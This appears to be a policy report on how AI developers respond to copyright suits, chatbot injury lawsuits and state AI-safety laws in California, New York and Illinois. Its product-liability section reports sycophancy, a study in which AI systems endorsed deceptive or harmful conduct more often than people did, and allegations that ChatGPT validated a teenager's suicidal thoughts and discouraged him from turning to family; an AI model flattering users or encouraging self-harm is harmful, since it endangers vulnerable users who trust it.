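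Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its headnotes for a very similar purpose. Unlike a chatbot, Ross's software found passages in court opinions and wrote nothing new.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group representing copyright owners, reads the ruling as a warning to chatbot developers. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, objects that the court should not have protected the headnotes at all. The ruling does at least undercut the idea that copying is fair merely because it is done to train an AI. A company that trains a legal chatbot on a rival's summaries has more reason to worry than one that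 trains a general model on novels.

In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, all three parties asked Judge Sidney Stein on 4 September to decide central issues without a trial. The Times argues that the two companies copied its journalism to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect reported facts, and cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper. It also relies on the Bartz and Kadrey rulings, neither of which binds a New York court. The Times points out that the authors in those cases had not shown that the models' output competed with their work.

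Stein had not ruled by early November. A judge in California had scheduled a 30 October hearing on a fair-use motion in litigation over the Mosaic language models. Williams (2026) surveyed the cases on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* and found the question unsettled. Two trial judges had held that training on books was fair use, one of them reluctantly, and apparently no appeals court had yet ruled on training a generative model.

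### What developers asked the government for

While these cases were in court, developers also asked the federal government to support their position. AI Progress is a coalition whose members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. In a letter to the White House science office on 14 March, AI Progress (2025) asked policymakers to confirm that fair use protects training on "publicly available works", but did not say whether these include books on pirate sites.

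The letter also opposed statutory licensing, under which the law would let developers use works for a set royalty. It argued that this would require paying owners for billions of works, including fragments and works by unknown authors. It asked the government to prohibit efforts to make companies disclose their datasets, saying disclosure would reveal trade secrets to foreign competitors and help people attack the models.

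A developer can believe that training is fair use and still tell an author whether it used her book, so the objection to disclosure does not follow from that belief. Secrecy also helps a defendant, because an author who does not know that a company copied her book can hardly sue over it. In the Bartz case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what was in its training data and later took it back. This left gaps in the evidence, and Alsup held them against the company.

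OpenAI had made its case the day before the coalition's letter, with a stronger appeal to national security. In a submission to the same office, its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data" and that, if American companies had no fair-use right to the same material, "the race for AI is effectively over". He criticised the European Union for letting owners opt out of data mining, and asked the US government to keep other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies. He also asked it to monitor litigation and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. OpenAI also used the submission to seek protection from state AI laws.

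The argument about China does not clearly separate having to pay for copyrighted work from losing access to it. Developers can get access by buying a licence, unless the owner refuses or cannot be found. The Justice Department was more careful when it intervened about eighteen months later. It took no position on whether licensing was feasible, and argued that compulsory payment would at least slow American companies and put them at a disadvantage.

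By then OpenAI had the government support in litigation that it had asked for, though its request may not have led to the filing. The White House had already said in March 2026 that training does not violate copyright law. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

### Whether it is only self-interest

Developers gain from the fair-use argument, but some of its defenders do not. The law professor Matthew Sag has written since 2009, years before ChatGPT existed, about technologies that must copy works to function, such as search engines. His theory of "non-expressive use" starts from the idea that copyright protects an author's communication of original expression to the public. Under his theory, a machine that copies a text to find patterns in it communicates none of that expression, so the copying alone does not take what copyright protects.

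Twenty briefs supported OpenAI in the New York litigation, including ones from law professors, library associations, Public Knowledge and the American Council of the Blind, Rijo reports. Some of these supporters have ties to the industry. The library associations and the council filed jointly with two technology trade groups, and the investment firm Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, submitted its own brief. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also filed jointly with a technology trade group in the Mosaic case (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026).

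The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is a more useful source because it filed in support of neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT's models is probably fair use, but does not think the same of the chatbot fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

Creators also have serious legal arguments. In a brief supporting the publishers, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative and that a working market for training licences already exists. It relies on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which gave more weight to whether a copier's use shared the original's purpose. The group also argues that knowingly using pirated sources should count heavily against a developer.

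Anthropic's choice of training data gives creators another argument. Alsup found that the company came to value well-written books most highly for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write as well as the authors did. Three months earlier, AI Progress, whose members included Anthropic, had said that models rely on patterns, not protectable expression. Both accounts can be true, because copyright protects an author's sentences but not her style. Still, Anthropic wanted good writing and relied on authors to supply it.

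Licensing deals show that developers can reach terms with some owners. OpenAI has a content and technology agreement with Axios, and Alsup noted that another large technology company had licensed books from a major publisher for training. But developers may sign such deals without thinking they need permission to train, since a licence can also buy live news, paywalled articles or protection from a lawsuit. Even a limited licensing market may weigh against fair use in New York, where the appeals court ruled in 1994 that the oil company Texaco could not freely photocopy journal articles, partly because publishers had a workable way to license such copies.

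Licensing would also be easier for large developers than for small ones. The Justice Department warns that compulsory fees could leave model training to the biggest technology companies. That would give those companies a reason to welcome the fees, yet they oppose them. They may do so out of conviction, or because they expect the fees to cost them more than they would gain from reduced competition.

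The Anthropic settlement is a partial test of the coalition's claim that a statutory scheme would be unworkable. Owners came forward for about 91 percent of the books it covered. But those were registered books with authors or publishers on record, and the same process would work much less well for billions of web pages, many of them anonymous.

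## How developers answer product liability claims over chatbots

In lawsuits over injuries to chatbot users, developers dispute, among other things, whether a chatbot is a product and whether it caused the harm. They dispute far less in copyright suits, where they mostly admit the copying and argue that the law allows it. Yet in August 2026 OpenAI backed a California bill that lets families sue over harm to children. Lawmakers had named the bill after a boy whose parents had sued OpenAI over his death.

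### What a claimant has to show

In a product liability case, the claimant must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it had a defect or lacked a necessary warning, that this caused an injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of injury. A maker can be strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. Claimants usually also allege negligence, which requires proof of carelessness but does not require the chatbot to count as a product.

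California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, lets a claimant prove a design defect in two ways. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or she can show that the design caused her injury, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

One contested design feature is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in an analysis for California legislators, traces sycophancy to training on human feedback, which tends to favour agreeable answers. The committee cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. Users also came to trust the flattering systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the trait. A developer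 could answer that a patient, friendly chatbot comforts many people who have little other support. The committee acknowledges such benefits, and a jury would have to weigh them against the risk.

In a claim over a missing warning, the claimant argues that the company knew of a danger and that a parent who had been warned of it would have acted differently. The claimant does not have to show that a better design was possible.

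### Garcia and the argument that a chatbot is speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Character Technologies is not a frontier developer, but Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders.

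The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that its conversations were speech, which the First Amendment protects. Some precedent supported them. US courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who fell gravely ill after relying on it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

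In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and her ruling does not bind other judges. In July 2026 the committee's staff said courts were still only beginning to deal with the speech question.

The speech defence may do better in another case. The law professor Cass Sunstein, whom the committee quotes, thinks that an AI has no First Amendment rights but that restricting its output could violate people's rights. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors add that when a small group carefully shapes a model's statements to reflect its own views, the output may well convey that group's ideas. A developer would have a strong argument if a state punished it for a chatbot's opinions on immigration. The argument is much weaker against a claim that the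 company failed to check a child's age or had no working response to a user in crisis, because a court can order the company to fix either failure without favouring any opinion.

### Raine and the argument that the user was responsible

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations.

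OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer. It argued that the user had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or evading its safeguards. It also argued that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that federal law on online content barred the claims.

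The argument from the terms of use is the weakest. Product liability law generally expects a maker to guard against misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's attorney general has since proposed rules under which a company cannot establish age merely by asking users or by stating a limit in its terms of service. A rule against discussing self-harm has a further problem, because the users most likely to break it are those who most need protection.

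The argument about other causes is more serious. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that ends a defendant's responsibility, except where the defendant's conduct made it foreseeable. ChatGPT also has so many users that some would die by suicide in any year whatever it told them. OpenAI's data suggest that roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, according to reporting that the committee cites, but that figure does not show how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT. A family therefore has to prove what happened to one person. Chat logs make this easier than in most suicide cases because they record what the user said, how the chatbot replied and how both changed over months, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

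OpenAI's defence under federal law relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability as publishers of information that somebody else provided. A developer can argue that a chatbot's answer derives from the user's prompts and other people's writing. But the model composes the answer, and at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not extend to AI-generated text. A developer that also invokes the First Amendment has to explain how an answer can be both somebody else's information and the developer's own speech.

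OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents soon after the Raines sued. In California, jurors may consider such later improvements when deciding whether a product was defective, but not whether its maker was negligent. The evidence the jury hears could therefore depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, even though the Raines also allege negligence.

The Raines' central allegation was still unproven in September 2026, when *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described it. Many more families and users had sued by then. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents claimants, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a coordinated proceeding now covers many of these complaints.

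### Crimes by users, and the states' lawsuits

OpenAI has a stronger defence when a user harms somebody else. A 20-year-old suspected of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack, including questions about firearms and when the student union was busiest. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the suspect planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

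A developer's defense depends heavily on what it knew. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted Canadian police. She later opened another account. The ban would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no sign of danger. It can still argue that such posts rarely lead to murder and that reporting every alarming user would invade the privacy of many harmless ones.

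In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting, and the state sued the company in June. The attorney general has also asked for legislation that would require companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes to pay heavy fines, compensate victims and submit to outside monitoring (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

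Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but their complaints have lawyers and long passages in common. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can usually win a case about deceptive claims without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death, so several of the defences in Raine would not help OpenAI much.

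The states also rely on OpenAI's promises about safety. They cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research as part of what they call a façade. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The break-in, which OpenAI handled through its catastrophic-risk framework, is now part of a consumer protection case. That gives any developer's lawyers a reason to be careful about what the company promises in its framework.

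### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California legislators had meanwhile begun to write duties for chatbot operators. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The definition can include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and they have further duties to users they know are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break.

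SB 243 also created a private right of action, which lets an injured person recover actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. OpenAI called the law a "meaningful move forward" in a statement to CNBC, which Newsio (2025) republished. By then legislators had weakened the bill enough for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to withdraw its support, as Tech Policy Press reported. One change was the removal of mandatory independent audits, which TechNet attributes to industry objections.

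Common Sense Media instead backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversation. Meta opposed it under its own name, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association lobbied against it, according to ArcaMax. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might amount to a total ban on children's use of these products, and promised a new one for the following year. His worry was reasonable, since it is hard to show that a general-purpose model is incapable of a harmful answer.

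OpenAI helped write the starting point for that bill. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to a developer's role in drafting it. One of them, Children Now, complained of "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law". The partners put the measure on hold. Legislators then used its framework in two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119.

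The opening section of SB 1119, as enacted, names the statute Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin in July 2027.

Much of Adam's Law resembles a catastrophic-risk framework, but it covers ordinary injuries to children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, take reasonable steps to reduce them and document what it did. If it lets children use the chatbot, it must publish a child safety policy, and an outside auditor must check its compliance. Unlike SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, Adam's Law also lets injured people sue.

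### What the negotiations changed

No frontier developer appears on the committee's July 2026 lists of SB 1119's supporters and opponents. The opposition came from trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. Nearly all of them said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill. TechNet warned of "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation", because a family could sue under both SB 243 and SB 1119 while a public prosecutor sued over the same conduct. The Chamber's coalition objected that prosecutors could win punitive damages without showing that anyone was harmed.

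These objections had some merit, since a company that missed one periodic notice could have faced a separate claim for every child who should have received it. Compared with the June version, the enacted text addresses several of the objections.

| Provision | Text of 25 June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches over which families can sue | Any violation | Failures in crisis response, protective design, default settings, AI notices or measures against harmful outputs |
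| Harm a family must show | Actual harm | Actual harm; more than $1,000 if financial, serious distress if emotional |
| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual; punitive damages not listed |
| Penalties sought by prosecutors | Up to $15,000 per intentional violation per child, plus punitive damages | Same maximum; punitive damages not listed |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, the first normally due by January 2029 |

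Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and with them the minimum damages of $1,000 for each breach. A family suing over the new duties has to prove its actual loss. The repeal appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before the new duties do.

But legislators kept the private right of action and preserved every remedy under other laws. Parents like the Raines can still bring a product liability claim and seek punitive damages under California's ordinary rules. Adam's Law may also help them, because it requires a company that learns of serious self-harm linked to its chatbot to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

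It is unclear how many of the changes OpenAI asked for. On Friday 28 August, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the families' right to sue, according to a Politico report relayed in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman had tried to reach the governor that week, although a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same day as the amendments. The timing suggests the final terms mattered to the company, but does not show that it wrote them.

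In the letter, OpenAI (2026) lists seven requirements it supports, including age checks, risk assessment before release, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. It does not list private lawsuits, though it praises the bill's "meaningful accountability". OpenAI also welcomed the bill's treatment of ChatGPT's memory. The June text would have made a child's conversations disappear within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The final text turns memory off by default but lets users aged 16 and 17 return to stored conversations.

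An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. She reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18. That slightly overstates the exemption, because a company that excludes children must still check ages or apply the protections to everyone, and must publish how it complies.

### Bills in Congress

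California's law covers one kind of chatbot and one group of users. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much broader federal bill, the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products, so courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, although claimants would still have to prove a defect and causation. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Some opponents of new liability laws argue that existing tort law already lets injured people sue.

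In October 2026, a House Democrat released another draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

### Whether OpenAI has accepted liability

OpenAI's position changed. In 2025 Lehane, its policy chief, expressed sympathy for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A year later, OpenAI supported a state law with binding duties, outside audits and penalties for injuries far smaller than the harms its Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI wrote to Newsom before the final vote, so it was not merely accepting a law it could no longer stop.

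OpenAI has been much less willing to accept liability than safety rules. It endorsed Adam's Law after legislators had limited what families could sue over and removed the explicit punitive damages, and it did not mention lawsuits among the provisions it praised. In court it has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and for the Florida shooting. These denials do not make its support insincere, since a company may contest a claim it thinks wrong and still support rules to prevent such deaths. Still, the evidence better fits a company that accepts safety rules with limited new liability than one that accepts general responsibility for injuries.

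Litigation and public pressure probably explain much of the timing. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued, and in December 2025 attorneys general from 42 states wrote to it and other AI companies about harm to children. By the summer of 2026 it faced Florida's lawsuit and nearly unanimous legislative support for SB 1119, so it had little chance of defeating the bill and good reason to influence its terms.

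## Whether the real divide is between voluntary and binding rules

OpenAI endorsed a binding law on chatbots and children while contesting bereaved families' claims in court. Developers may therefore care less about which harm a rule addresses than about what the rule can make them do. State bills on catastrophic risk can help test this, because they address roughly the same rare harms but differ on whether they impose duties and whether a company that causes a catastrophe would owe damages.

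Three possible dividing lines lead to different predictions about these bills.

- Distant against present harm: developers should support binding laws on catastrophic risk, even laws that make them pay for catastrophes, and oppose laws on discrimination, copying or injured users.
- Voluntary against binding rules: developers should oppose any law that turns their frameworks into duties, however remote the harm.
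- Disclosure enforced by officials against damages won by private claimants: developers should accept laws that make them publish and report, and resist any that let victims recover money, including victims of a catastrophe.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024, the year most frontier developers promised governments that they would write frameworks. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training began and to undergo independent audits under standards set by a new state board.

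SB 1047 would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Only public officials could have sued under it, but the attorney general could have sought damages as well as penalties. Victims would have had to rely on ordinary injury law.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that companies might leave California. Wiener replied, in a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them. He added that large developers had already committed to doing what the bill called for.

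Google and Meta objected too, although some of the developers' own employees publicly supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, and legislators made several, including one that stopped the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

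OpenAI, Google and Meta therefore opposed a law on the same harms their frameworks were meant to prevent, which is strong evidence against the divide being between distant and present harm. Their opposition does not show which of the other two divides is the real one, because SB 1047 was binding and also exposed developers to damages. A company that sincerely wanted one federal law instead of many state laws would also have opposed it.

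### What SB 53 lost before it passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended making developers disclose how they assess risk, having outsiders check their work, collecting reports of dangerous incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The experts cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. Frontier developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do.

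Wiener based SB 53 on the report. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. He left out liability for catastrophic harm, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls the most controversial provision of SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress had attacked that provision the year before.

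A requirement for annual independent audits lasted longer. An Assembly committee added it in July 2025, with audits to begin in 2030 so that a profession of AI auditors had time to develop, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the requirement at the end of August. By the final vote they had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury.

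The committee's staff wrote that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponents had asked for each one. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had talked with TechNet. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had requested individual edits. The newspaper later reported that it had sought records from a legislative committee, which withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office. Industry opposition did weaken the bill, but no public evidence links the removal of the audits to a particular developer.

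Anthropic was the only frontier developer to support SB 53 publicly before it passed. In its letter to legislators, it said the bill would formalise what it and others already did, and that without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. That is a good commercial reason as well as a safety one, since a company that already pays for testing gains when its rivals must pay too. Anthropic also praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

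OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California on the company's behalf to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI said it had done. Under this proposal, the company would have met the state's requirements without doing anything new, but it would still have had obligations under the European code. That code does not require a developer to publish its framework in full (Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*).

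Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but the committee's list of registered opponents contains no frontier developer. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, and most executives stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). Meta did, however, launch a political fund to resist state regulation more broadly.

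The trade groups were more open about their opposition. Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the software trade group BSA opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These three groups complained in a joint letter that a developer could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. But $1 million is the maximum, and the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

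Their argument about company size was better. They said SB 53 should cover any model that posed a catastrophic risk, regardless of who made it, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The *California Report* had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The argument is odd coming from an industry whose other representatives had said SB 1047 would crush small companies, but a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company's model helped to make it.

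Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Five months later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic had taken no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December caps those fines at $1 million and $3 million. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

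An early version of the RAISE Act also required independent audits. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes the removal of this requirement to industry opposition, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) mentions months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Neither source names a company. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since cited its work with legislators in California and New York as evidence that it supports safety rules with penalties.

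California and New York thus ended up with similar laws, both without audits or liability for catastrophes. Developers would be expected to accept such laws if they mainly object to private damages. But legislators had already removed the provisions that would have shown how firmly developers objected to them. A bill in Illinois raised the question of damages directly.

### The Illinois shield

In February 2026 State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes. The bill defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way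 that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it had published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims who could prove only carelessness would have recovered nothing from a developer that met these conditions. The shield did not cover smaller harms, so a developer that might have avoided liability for carelessness that led to a hundred deaths could still have been liable for carelessness that led to one.

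A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had asked California to accept almost the same two alternatives the previous August. Illinois legislators considered SB 3444 along with other AI bills at a hearing on 9 April 2026. Cutinello (2026) describes the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI" in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team testified in its favour. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and that inconsistent state rules could cause friction without improving safety.

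Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Legal scholars also criticized the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whether or not they were at fault. PPC Land (2026) gives nuclear plant operators as an example. US law also requires the nuclear industry to contribute to insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident, whereas SB 3444 did not require insurance.

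A developer could not pay the damages from the worst catastrophes, which is a reason to prefer rules that apply beforehand. But SB 3444 contained almost no such rules. A developer that published nothing would only have lost its liability shield. The shield began at $1 billion, less than Anthropic had agreed to pay authors over pirated books, so the largest developers could afford some of the claims it would have blocked.

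Of the six bills, SB 3444 shows most clearly where developers draw the line. Its liability shield covered only catastrophes, so it would not have helped OpenAI against the Raine family, the Florida shooting victims or The New York Times. If OpenAI objected only to liability for present harms, it had no reason to support that shield.

### Anthropic's alternative and OpenAI's reversal

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, a bill from Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen that covered both catastrophic risk and child safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Companies with widely used chatbots would have had to publish plans for protecting children and report any child's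 death or injury to the attorney general within 15 days.

Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic was therefore willing to support liability for a present harm, which would be unexpected if developers accepted rules only for distant harms or opposed all private damages. But the bill would probably have burdened Anthropic less than OpenAI. Its child-safety duties applied to chatbots that minors were foreseeably likely to use, and Anthropic does not allow users under 18. The bill's definition of risk also covered only behaviour that would count as intentional or reckless if a human had engaged in it.

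The shield had little prospect of passing. Cunningham, its sponsor, told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, said its polling found that 90 percent of people in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability.

In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. In written testimony to the state senate, Niedermeyer said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it offered a path towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement.

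This explanation is hard to accept in full. The bill's safety protocol and transparency report were conditions for obtaining the shield, so without the shield there was little left to support. But OpenAI had been asking states to recognise federal and European rules since 2025, without mentioning liability, and may have cared more about the bill's recognition of those rules. Either way, it gave up the shield after a public backlash and after the sponsor had said that sweeping relief was unlikely to survive. On 22 May the senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

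### SB 315 and the return of audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315. Transformer traces SB 315 to SB 3261, but it has the same title as SB 3312, another of Edly-Allen's bills, which dealt only with catastrophic risk. Like SB 3312, SB 315 omits the child-safety provisions. It is unclear who asked legislators to leave them out.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Like the laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It is also the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers, which must take place every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial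 interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

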